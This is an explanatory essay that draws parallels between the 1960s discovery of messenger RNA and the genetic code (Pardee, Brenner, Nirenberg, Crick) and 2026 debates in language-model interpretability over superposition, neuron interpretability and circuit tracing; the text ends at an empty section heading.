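Some *E. coli* cells can pass a copy of their chromosome to others, which receive the donor's genes but almost none of its other contents. Pardee, Jacob and Monod mixed donors that had a working gene for the enzyme with recipients whose gene for it was broken. The donors were not making any enzyme because no lactose or similar substance was present. The researchers then used an antibiotic to stop the donors from making the enzyme, so any that appeared had to come from recipients that had acquired the working gene.

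The enzyme appeared about three minutes after the gene entered the cell, and the cell then made it at a constant rate for an hour or more before stopping. The late stop led Jacob and Monod to the repressor, which the recipients had lacked and now had to build up from a donor gene. The early start mattered for the question of the template.

Suppose a gene makes templates at a steady rate *k* and each lasts for an average time *τ*. After a time *t* the cell has

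N(t) = kτ(1 − e^(−t/τ))

templates. If they are very stable, this is close to *kt*, so the cell has twice as many after ten minutes as after five, and makes the enzyme twice as fast. If they last only two minutes on average, the number has reached 92% of its maximum after five minutes and 99% after ten, and production is nearly constant. Constant production was what the Paris group saw. Either the template was short-lived, or the cell was making the enzyme directly on the gene.

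Pardee and a student, Monica Riley, then tested what happens when the gene is destroyed. Back in Berkeley, they labeled the donors' DNA with radioactive phosphorus, let the recipients acquire the gene and start making the enzyme, and then froze the recipients. As the phosphorus decayed, it broke up the DNA. When they thawed the cells, the ability to make the enzyme had declined as the gene was destroyed. If stable ribosomes dedicated to the enzyme existed, they would have kept making it after the gene was gone.

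### Good Friday, 1960

On 15 April 1960 Jacob described these results to a few colleagues, including Francis Crick, in Brenner's rooms at King's College, Cambridge. The Paris group had been thinking about an unstable intermediate between gene and protein, but did not know which molecule it was. As Jacob talked, Brenner and Crick realised that Volkin and Astrachan had already found it. Their RNA was short-lived and had the base composition of the phage's genes.

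The other difficulties then disappeared. If the ribosome can read any message, its own RNA is part of the machinery and need not resemble the genes in composition or length. It can also last for generations even if the messages are short-lived. That summer, Brenner and Jacob were both due to visit the California Institute of Technology, where Meselson had developed a way of separating molecules by density. By the end of the evening they had planned an experiment.

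### Old ribosomes, new protein

They grew bacteria in a medium containing heavy forms of carbon and nitrogen, so that every ribosome was heavy. Then they infected the bacteria with phage T4 and immediately moved them to an ordinary medium, where any ribosome built after the infection would be light. They labelled the new RNA with radioactive phosphorus and, in separate experiments, the new protein with radioactive sulphur. They then broke the cells open and spun the ribosomes in a solution of caesium chloride. The solution becomes denser towards the bottom of the tube, and each particle settles where its density matches the solution's.

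Brenner, Jacob and Meselson considered three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Light ribosomes after infection? | Where is the new RNA? | Where does phage protein form? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ribosome holds its own template | Yes | In light ribosomes | On light ribosomes |
| Phage protein forms directly on DNA, and the new RNA only disables the old ribosomes | No | In heavy ribosomes | On the DNA |
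| A messenger brings instructions to any ribosome | No | In heavy ribosomes | On heavy ribosomes |

At first the experiment failed because the ribosomes fell apart in the centrifuge. Magnesium holds a ribosome together, and Brenner realised one afternoon at the beach that the caesium in the solution was displacing it. With much more magnesium added, the ribosomes stayed whole.

The infected bacteria had made no detectable light ribosomes. The new RNA was attached to heavy ones, and much of it disappeared after the bacteria grew for a while without radioactive phosphorus. These results ruled out the template hypothesis but not the second one in the table, which predicts the same RNA results. The protein measurement distinguished between the two remaining hypotheses. Newly labelled protein appeared briefly on the heavy ribosomes and then moved off them, which indicated that ribosomes made before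 the infection were making phage protein from the new RNA.

This result came from infected cells, and phage infection might have been a special case. François Gros, James Watson, Walter Gilbert and colleagues, mostly at Harvard, addressed that objection in parallel by giving uninfected *E. coli* radioactive material for well under a minute. Such a short pulse favours RNA with a high turnover, because stable RNA has little time to take up the label. They too found an unstable RNA that attaches to ribosomes, and *Nature* published both papers in the same issue in May 1961. *The Roles of RNA in the Synthesis of Protein* describes how Watson's Nobel lecture in December 1962 gave an essentially correct picture of protein synthesis, with messenger RNA as one of only three kinds of RNA then known.

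Jacob and Monod also overgeneralised. They made rapid breakdown part of their description of the messenger because it explained how bacteria change their proteins so quickly, but many messengers in animal cells last for hours or days.

### Why nobody saw it earlier

Volkin and Astrachan published four years before the meeting in Cambridge. Brenner and Crick knew about the RNA that Volkin and Astrachan had found and about the base compositions, so ignorance explains little of the delay. Biologists could explain each awkward fact without giving up the template belief. The RNA in infected cells could be a precursor of DNA. The lactose enzyme could form directly on its gene. To explain the base compositions, Robert Sinsheimer suggested in 1959 that cells treat A and C as one symbol and G and T as another, so that two species could encode the same message with very different amounts of G and C.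 Crick reviewed the problem that year and considered whether much of the DNA might code for no protein.

These ideas were reasonable, but each addressed only one fact, and together they required several unrelated coincidences. Anyone who had looked at the facts together and asked what single change would explain them all would have had a good chance of finding it. Few people had reason to try, because the template belief was built into the wording of other questions, such as how ribosomal RNA encodes a protein, and nobody was testing it.

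Messenger RNA was also scarce. It makes up a few per cent of a bacterium's RNA, so any measurement of total RNA mostly measures ribosomal RNA. Transfer RNA had gone unnoticed for a similar reason.

A contradictory finding is not always enough reason to drop a belief, because many anomalies turn out to be errors. In this case, nobody had a worked-out alternative until April 1960 either. Researchers started the experiment that decided the matter about two months later.

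### A disputed belief about neurons

Many interpretability researchers believe that superposition explains why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. If so, neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers first have to separate the features that share them, which is what sparse autoencoders are for. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the startup Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. He presents this as a working hypothesis and admits that the old evidence had convinced him too.

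The comparison with ribosomes is an inference that could support either side, and neither side's case depends on it. Superposition could be the belief that everyone has built on without testing it properly. But biologists also credited ribosomal RNA, which was abundant and conspicuous, with the role of messenger RNA, which was harder to see, and a defender of superposition could say that neurons are likewise credited with the role of something less visible.

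### The case for superposition

Some neurons look hopeless to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. By Cammarata's account, the median neuron in that model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

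Neurons that respond to several features do not prove superposition, though, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. The features may instead have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. In a layer with two neurons, for instance, red could be (0.7, 0.7) and green (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons would respond to both colours, but the layer would have only as many features as neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explain AlexNet, an image network from 2012, less completely and less clearly than principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. That is evidence against using neurons as the unit of study, but it does not show that AlexNet stores more features than it has neurons.

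The theoretical argument for superposition is stronger. A forum comment, *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, argues that if features are sparse and the problem is hard enough, a well-trained network would waste capacity by not overlapping them. The commenter finds it more surprising that single neurons ever correspond to features than that features overlap. Language models also seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks learn superposition when features are rare enough. Believers in the ribosomal template never had comparable evidence, because nobody had built even an artificial ribosome that worked the way they imagined.

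If features overlap, a connection that serves one feature will also link others that share its directions. These accidental links are called interference weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for them by training a one-layer language model and measuring whether each connection between features affects the output and whether it helps. Anthropic researchers had earlier noticed that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of words because the features they linked were never active together, and had suspected interference. This research may explain why circuits are hard to read, but it is not independent evidence for superposition, because it starts by dividing the network into the kind of features that superposition implies.

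Evidence from a circuit in a real network was much thinner. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature in an unlikely combination of neurons, from which later layers could recover it.

### What Cammarata thinks went wrong

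Cammarata now says that nothing in the network uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, describes the new analysis. Cammarata's team traced signals and cut connections, and found that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera. A car seen from the front activates them, and the signal then goes to both car and dog circuits.

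If that is right, this is an example of composition, in which the network represents a thing by combining properties that each make sense alone, such as "car" and "facing forward". A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had already distinguished composition from superposition and pointed out that they generalise very differently.

According to 高, the team also has a new explanation for InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars. It now thinks that the neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat, and that round shapes suppress it. The old method generated an artificial picture that activated the neuron as strongly as possible, but the training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in it. With the new method, the team keeps the generated picture closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also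 looks at what turns the neuron off.

Cammarata proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new responses from existing ones during training, as a branch grows offshoots. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last responses would call the neuron polysemantic.

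The two accounts differ on what happens when a network runs short of neurons. Under superposition, it starts putting unrelated things together because they don't interfere. On Cammarata's account, it keeps related things together and covers them more coarsely, so one neuron handles all cars where a larger network would have a neuron for each of several types.

The best evidence for this so far comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design features that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. If the original was hard to interpret simply because it had too few neurons for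 what it needed to learn, the retrained network should have been about as hard to interpret.

In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one of the network's early layers from 480 neurons to 10 and trained it from scratch. This layer has no bypass, so everything must go through those 10 neurons. All of them were interpretable, and one did the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This second experiment does little to distinguish the two accounts, because both would predict a layer of 10 clean neurons that had lost a lot of detail. Curves are common in photographs, and Elhage and colleagues' small networks did not overlap common features either, but dropped the less important ones.

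### From pictures to language models

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started, which used GPT-4 to try to explain GPT-2's neurons, succeeded for fewer than 2% of them.

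Cammarata gives several reasons not to rely on the 90% figure. The figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one thing. Finally, the tools make mistakes. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the software missed because it looked only at earlier words.

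The companion study, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, has firmer measurements. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture of experts", which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks. They made three main findings:

- Only strong activations matter much. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.
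- Most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. They judged this by what drives a neuron and what later parts do with its output, and not only by the text that activates it.
- Short descriptions predict behaviour. AI agents wrote them, and a second model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

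They also replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. This is better evidence than the 95%, because random text is an easy comparison, and Heap and colleagues' results show that descriptions can be accurate even for an untrained network. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, including one that is mainly about Colorado and occasionally about tornadoes.

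Others have reached similar conclusions with different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's activity as SAE features do, and used neurons to trace circuits. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is some evidence against superposition in neurons, because a neuron always adds the same pattern, scaled up or down, so one that served two unrelated features would tend to add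 something for both.

### The objections

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, reports the reactions of three researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

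Potts's "hunch" was fairer in October than after the companion study in November. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Someone could have a good one-line description of every neuron in a model and still not be able to explain how a few hundred thousand of them together produce an answer.

That number is realistic. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their error may rise by only 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire study. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of ordinary models show the same pattern, with the number of neurons rising between 1.4-fold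 and about sixfold. The model Goodfire chose also looks sparser than most, partly because the study left out a sub-network that is always on. Including it raised the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%.

These results make Hilton's worry more concrete, but they provide little evidence about superposition, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token even if each neuron had a single clear job.

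The choice of text bears on superposition more directly. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what documents Goodfire used, and would like to see the same tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, strings known to make models behave oddly, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, arguing that the point of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Such tests would also help with rare features. A sample of ordinary text will contain few of them, so a study could find clean neurons because it seldom tested the features that should be in superposition.

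*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) takes a position between the two sides. A language model's layers communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors expects superposition in this stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If so, both sides could be right about different parts of the same network. Clean neurons would also not be enough to make circuits easy to read, since interference weights can arise whenever neurons communicate through a crowded residual stream.

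### What would separate the two accounts

Counting the neurons that seem to have one job will not settle the dispute, because the count depends on how generous the judge is. "Recursive generalization" makes this worse, because with enough steps a clever person or model can connect almost anything to almost anything else, much as the coding theorists could always find a way to get to 20. One safeguard is to mix real pairs of meanings from the same neuron with random pairs, and have judges rate how closely the meanings in each pair are related without knowing which pairs are real.

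A better experiment would test a prediction on which the accounts disagree, and Cammarata's description of them suggests one. With superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so the combination it ends up with is close to arbitrary. With generalisation, the combination follows from what the features have in common. Researchers could therefore train the same language model several times from different random starting weights. If a neuron in one copy responds to both A and B, they would find the neurons for A in the other copies and count how often these also respond to B. Under superposition, A should usually be paired with a different feature each time, whereas under recursive generalisation the same pairs should recur.

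The comparison needs to control for how often A and B occur together. Superposition favours pairs that rarely occur together, and that alone would make some partners recur. The comparison should also include rare features. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues found that few neurons recur across copies of GPT-2, but this does not answer the question, because two networks could divide the same related meanings differently among their neurons.

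A second test would check whether later layers read combinations of neurons, as *Zoom In* proposed they do for cars. Researchers would remove only the pattern for a feature that an SAE finds spread across many neurons, which changes each neuron slightly. Then they would make random changes of the same size to the same neurons. If removing the pattern destroys one specific ability and the random changes do not, something in the network depends on the combination. If both have equally little effect, the SAE's feature was probably not a working part of the network. Linsefors's view predicts little sign of superposition among the neurons and plenty in the residual stream.

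## Reading the code with synthetic RNA and frameshift mutants

In May 1961, the month *Nature* published the evidence for messenger RNA, two biochemists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave ribosomes an artificial RNA message to see what protein they would make. By the end of the year, four biologists in Cambridge, England, had worked out how many bases make up a codon by making successive mutations in a gene. Both groups intervened in the same mechanism, and each learned something the other's experiment could not show.

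### An extract with nothing to read

Marshall Nirenberg had worked on sugar transport and enzyme purification before he came to the NIH in 1957. In a 2004 memoir, he recalls deciding two years after arriving to find out whether RNA or DNA directs protein synthesis in a cell-free extract. He had no experience in the field, which already included some of the best biochemists in the world. A colleague, Bruce Ames, called the plan "suicidal".

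Nirenberg first tried to make a bacterial enzyme, penicillinase. RNA from the ribosomes of bacteria that produced it raised the yield by only 10% to 15%, too small an effect to be useful for further experiments. Heinrich Matthaei, a German plant physiologist, then joined him, and they switched to measuring radioactive amino acids in protein, much as Zamecnik's group had done with rat liver.

Their extract came from *E. coli*. It contained ribosomes, transfer RNA and enzymes, but also the bacterium's own messages, which kept protein synthesis going whatever the experimenters added. So they added an enzyme that destroys DNA, which stopped new messages from forming, and waited about 40 minutes until synthesis had almost ceased. The machinery still worked, but few messages were left for it to translate. They also learned to freeze the extract without spoiling it, and replaced a slow washing procedure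 with a filter. These changes let them do in one day work that had taken eight to ten days.

Nirenberg and Matthaei tried natural RNA first. RNA from the tobacco mosaic virus raised the uptake of the amino acid valine from 42 to 872 counts per minute per milligram of protein, while the same weight of *E. coli* ribosomal RNA raised it only to 75. They inferred that most ribosomal RNA might not be a template, and called its function an enigma.

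### The message UUUUUU

Next they used poly-U, an artificial RNA whose only base is U. Before leaving for a month in Berkeley, Nirenberg left instructions for 20 mixtures. Each contained all 20 amino acids, with a different one made radioactive. According to Sharrer, in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*, Matthaei tested the mixtures on 27 May. Only the mixture with radioactive phenylalanine produced highly radioactive protein.

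The published paper gives these figures, again in counts per minute for each milligram of protein:

| Radioactive amino acids | Without poly-U | With poly-U |
|---|---|---|
| Phenylalanine | 68 | 38,300 |
| Glycine, alanine, serine, aspartic acid and glutamic acid together | 20 | 33 |
| Cysteine | 95 | 113 |
| Eleven others together | 276 | 899 |

Phenylalanine rose more than 500-fold. The eleven amino acids in the last row rose too, but by less than 2% as much.

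In another run, poly-A and poly-C had no effect on phenylalanine incorporation. A mixture of poly-U and poly-A also had no effect, because the two pair up into a helix and a ribosome needs a single strand. Removing the ribosomes, the soluble fraction or the ATP supply cut the count from 29,500 to about 100 or less. Leaving out the other 19 amino acids made no difference, as expected if the product contained only phenylalanine.

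Nirenberg thought nobody would believe the result unless his group identified the product chemically. He went downstairs to ask about chains of pure phenylalanine. Michael Sela, the only person in the laboratory there, told him that they dissolve in almost nothing except hydrobromic acid mixed with acetic acid. Fifteen years later Nirenberg learned that Sela had been the only person in the world who knew this. The radioactive product dissolved in that mixture and in none of the other solvents the group tried.

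The experiment did not show how many U's specify one phenylalanine. Nirenberg and Matthaei wrote that it might be one or more. In a note added before printing, they reported that the extract was using about one U for each phenylalanine it joined. This ratio is weak evidence for a single-base codon, because ribosomes can read the same message repeatedly.

### Did it help to be an outsider?

Nirenberg did not belong to the RNA Tie Club, and only about 35 people heard him announce the result in Moscow that August. Crick arranged for him to repeat the talk at a large symposium, where the audience was extremely enthusiastic. Even so, Nirenberg never became as well known as the theorists. Scientific American's *Marshall Nirenberg, forgotten father of the genetic code, dies* reports that he reacted with "That's awful!" when he came across a new biography of Crick in 2006 subtitled *Discoverer of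 the Genetic Code*.

Ignorance of the theory may not have helped him. The comma-free code ruled out UUU, so anyone who trusted it had a reason not to try poly-U. But it also ruled out AAA, and Alfred Tissières still tried poly-A in the laboratory of Watson, who was a member of the club. Mirko Beljansky spent a year on poly-A in Severo Ochoa's laboratory in New York. Both failed because poly-A directs the production of a chain of pure lysine, which stays dissolved in the acid that makes other proteins clump together, so the filter or centrifuge never catches it.

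At least three laboratories therefore had the idea independently, and Nirenberg and Matthaei happened to try a base whose product their assay could detect. They also had an extract with very little activity of its own, which they needed because they had set out to discover whether RNA directs protein synthesis at all. That low activity made the effect of poly-U unmistakable.

### From one codon to sixty-four

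Ochoa had shared a Nobel Prize for work on an enzyme that joins RNA bases in random order, and his laboratory was soon using this random RNA to decipher more codons. Nirenberg heard about this from one of Ochoa's colleagues while answering questions after a talk. He flew home depressed and started making random RNA himself the next day.

Random RNA is informative because an experimenter can choose the proportions of the bases. Suppose a batch is 80% A and 20% C. The expected frequencies of the triplets are:

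- AAA: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%
- AAC, ACA and CAA: 12.8% each
- ACC, CAC and CCA: 3.2% each
- CCC: 0.8%

Lysine's codon is AAA. The extract should use an amino acid a quarter as often as lysine if its only codon has two A's and a C, and a sixteenth as often if that codon has one A and two C's. Nirenberg's group compared five batches with different proportions of A and C, and found that asparagine and glutamine fitted the first pattern and histidine the second. Biochemists worked out the base composition of about 50 codons this way, according to the lecture *The genetic code* (Nirenberg, 1968). But the method could not distinguish AAC from ACA or CAA, which contain the same bases.

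Nirenberg and Philip Leder solved that problem with a simpler assay, described in *RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis* (1964). A ribosome binds the matching transfer RNA before any amino acids bond to each other, so binding might not require a whole message. Nirenberg and Leder mixed ribosomes with a single triplet and with transfer RNA carrying a radioactive amino acid, then poured the mixture through a filter that catches ribosomes and anything attached to them. Unattached transfer RNA washes through. UUU made the transfer RNA for phenylalanine stick to the ribosomes and UU did not, which was direct evidence that a codon has three bases. GUU, UGU and UUG contain the same bases in different orders, and they turned out to code for valine, cysteine and leucine.

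Most of the 64 triplets had never been made. Leder saw an advertisement for pairs of bases at $1,500 each, and the group bought all 16 possible pairs as starting material. Nirenberg, Leder and colleagues had already tested 19 triplets, and they added 26 more in *RNA Codewords and Protein Synthesis, VII* (1965). Making the full set and testing each triplet against 20 amino acids took about a year.

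Har Gobind Khorana, a chemist at the University of Wisconsin, instead studied the code with long RNA messages of exactly known sequence. Khorana (1968), in *Nucleic acid synthesis in the study of the genetic code*, explains that chemists at the time could build DNA strands of only 10 to 15 bases. So his group made short strands with a repeating pattern, used one enzyme to copy them into long DNA, and used another to copy one strand of that DNA into RNA.

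The protein made from a repeating RNA depended on the length of the repeating unit. With two bases, as in UCUCUC, the ribosome reads UCU and CUC alternately, so the protein alternates between serine and leucine. With three, as in AAGAAG, the ribosome reads the same triplet over and over. That triplet is AAG, AGA or GAA, depending on where the ribosome starts, so the RNA can produce up to three different proteins, each with a single amino acid. With four, the ribosome reads four triplets in rotation. Khorana reports that all these predictions held.

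The repeating messages still left the assignments ambiguous. UCUCUC shows that one of UCU and CUC means serine and the other leucine, but not which. A repeating UUC, which contains UCU but not CUC, does not resolve this. It yields both serine and leucine again, along with phenylalanine, because it also contains CUU, another codon for leucine.

The binding assay could resolve such cases, but the effect it measured was often very small. Some triplets also bound the wrong transfer RNA, and some real codons bound none. Khorana therefore credits most of the table to the two methods together, often with evidence from living cells.

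Experiments in living cells were most important for identifying the three stop codons. Normal bacteria have no transfer RNA for these codons, so a binding test detects nothing, which is also the result when the test fails on a codon that specifies an amino acid. Geneticists identified stop codons from mutations that cut a protein short. In phage T4, such mutations at different points in one gene produced protein chains of different lengths.

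The test-tube conditions also hid how protein synthesis starts. A ribosome in *E. coli* normally begins at AUG or, less often, GUG, and poly-U contains neither. Poly-U worked because the extracts had two or three times too much magnesium, which lets ribosomes start anywhere. When Khorana's group reduced the magnesium, only messages with a start codon were translated promptly.

Crick and his colleagues predicted at the end of 1961 that the code might be solved within a year. It took until 1966.

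### Adding a base, and another, and another

The Cambridge group worked with living phages and didn't know the sequence of the gene they were studying or of its protein. In *General Nature of the Genetic Code for Proteins*, Crick, Barnett and colleagues (1961) used a gene that phage T4 needs to grow on one strain of *E. coli* but not on another. They could therefore grow any mutant on the second strain, then spread it on the first to see whether the gene worked.

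They began with a mutant made with proflavin, a dye they believed adds or removes a base. Some of its descendants regained the ability to grow. Nearly all of these still had the original mutation, with a second one nearby. When the researchers separated the two mutations, they found that the second also disabled the gene on its own, so the two had cancelled each other out.

Their explanation was that the cell reads the gene from a fixed starting point, three bases at a time. An English sentence of three-letter words shows why this would produce the results they saw:

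| Change | How the sentence reads |
|---|---|
| None | THE OLD DOG BIT THE MAN AND RAN OFF |
| One letter added | THE **X**OL DDO GBI TTH EMA NAN DRA NOF F |
| One added, one removed | THE **X**OL DDO BIT THE MAN AND RAN OFF |
| Two added | THE **X**OL D**X**D OGB ITT HEM ANA NDR ANO FF |
| Three added | THE **X**OL D**X**D OG**X** BIT THE MAN AND RAN OFF |

In a message read as three-letter words, one extra letter garbles every word after it. Removing a letter further on restores the words after that point, and so does adding two more letters, for three in all. If the words had four letters, it would take four additions to restore the rest of the message.

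Crick and colleagues labelled the first mutation "plus" and those that cancelled it "minus", without knowing which were additions. They then looked for mutations that cancelled the minuses, and so on, until they had about 80. When they combined mutations of the same sign, all 14 pairs failed to grow, as the theory required, and all six triples grew.

Pairs with opposite signs provided a more demanding test, because some of them failed to grow. The researchers supposed that the garbled stretch between the two mutations sometimes contains an unacceptable triplet. Stop codons, which geneticists identified later, would have this effect. The researchers used earlier results to estimate where such triplets lay, and correctly predicted which 19 of 28 new pairs would grow and which 9 would not.

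They also tested whether reading starts from a fixed point. One deletion removes the boundary between this gene and its neighbour. Normally, damage to the neighbour does not affect the gene, but with the boundary gone, adding or removing a base in the neighbour could disable both genes. This is hard to reconcile with the comma-free code, in which a ribosome would find its place again soon after the damage.

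The same data suggested that most triplets code for an amino acid. If only 20 of the 64 did, the chance that ten triplets in a row, read in the wrong frame, would all code for one is (20/64)¹⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. If 61 did, the chance is about 62%. The mutations that cancelled each other were often far apart, with many misread triplets between them, so more than 20 triplets must code for amino acids.

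The experiment succeeded partly by luck, because the researchers had chosen a region that this protein can do without. A triple mutant still has a garbled stretch and at least one amino acid too many or too few, which most proteins would not tolerate. The researchers also had not quite proved that a codon has three bases. If each mutation had added or removed two bases, a codon would have six. They thought this unlikely, because two different kinds of chemical would both have to add or remove bases in even numbers.

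In the last paragraphs of their paper, Crick and colleagues combined their genetics, which could not reveal what any codon means, with the poly-U experiment, which could not reveal how long a codon is. They concluded that phenylalanine's codon is probably three U's. Cobb writes in *A breakthrough from 60 years ago* (2021) that the paper's elegant argument still inspires scientists.

### Swapping Texas for California

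Researchers also intervene on language models to find out how a mechanism works. They can set any internal number to any value, which no biologist could do with a cell, but they first have to decide which numbers to change. Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to decide, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on one prompt.

The graph comes from a version of the model in which part has been replaced with something more readable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build the replacement, called a cross-layer transcoder, which substitutes features for the model's neurons. The transcoder takes the input to the neurons at each layer and predicts their output at that layer and every later one, as Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes.

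For a given prompt, the researchers copy the model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. They add "error nodes" to correct for the transcoder's errors. The influences on each feature then add up. If a feature that favours the word "Austin" gets 5 units of input from Texas features, 3 from "capital" features and 2 from error nodes, then 20% of its input is unexplained. The researchers remove the weakest connections and group related features by hand.

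Lindsey and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis and test it on the real model. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they suppressed one group of features at a time:

- Without the Dallas features, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals.
- Without the features that favour naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals.
- Without the "capital" features, the Texas features stayed largely as they were, which fits a graph in which the two are separate inputs.

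The researchers turned "Austin" into "Sacramento" by swapping Texas features for California features. They took the California features from a second prompt, about the state containing Oakland, which they had traced in the same way. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

The swap resembles the poly-U experiment, though neither group of researchers makes the comparison. In both, researchers supply a known signal and check whether the output changes to match. A general disturbance might have stopped the model from outputting "Austin", but it would be unlikely to have produced the capital of the state that the researchers had swapped in.

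Adding a chosen signal in this way is often called steering. Another steering experiment had a control as clear as poly-A and poly-C. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" from another poem. Doing this at the line break changed the final word, but doing it at any other position had no effect.

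In 1961, Nirenberg and Matthaei could wait until their extract had almost no RNA of its own left to read, whereas a language model goes on computing everything else during an experiment. To overcome this, Lindsey and colleagues often set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, which it would not reach in ordinary use. A change that large might make the model do something it does not normally do, as excess magnesium did with ribosomes. Checking whether a smaller change has a weaker effect of the same kind would give some protection against this.

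The published examples come from the roughly one quarter of prompts where the method gave satisfying insight. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They do not know whether the model didn't plan in the other poems or the transcoder missed the features.

### When the replacement differs from the model

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original on only 50% of prompts. Error nodes close this gap on the traced prompt, but they would do so however poor the transcoder was, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. The error nodes are also fixed numbers, so they may no longer be correct once a researcher changes something.

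Some of the tests are also weaker than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the layers before a chosen point at the values the graph predicts, so any effect they measure in those layers is bound to match the graph. They acknowledge this and rely most on changes in the model's actual output, which can differ from the graph's predictions.

The strongest criticism from 2026 is that cross-layer transcoders can get the steps of a computation wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested one on a small artificial network that computes a logical function, so the researchers knew the true circuit. The transcoder sometimes replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs.

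Suppose the first layer of a network turns P into Q, and the second turns Q into R. A faithful account needs a feature in each layer. But a cross-layer transcoder can match both layers' outputs with a single feature that detects P, then writes Q into the first layer's output and R into the second's. Training rewards using few features, so it can favour this false account.

Removing Q from the real network would expose the mistake, because R would disappear, whereas the one-step account implies that R would stay. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which Anthropic posted on its Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, had already warned that transcoders can go wrong in a similar way.

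The evidence from real language models is preliminary. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how several groups have rebuilt the method for open models, and one public library supports both kinds of transcoder, so other researchers can investigate this further.

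This criticism casts less doubt on the main finding of the Dallas example, that an intermediate step exists, than on the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The bias it identifies removes intermediate steps, which would produce spurious shortcuts. The swap to California also confirmed the intermediate step in the real model.

### Backups and combinations

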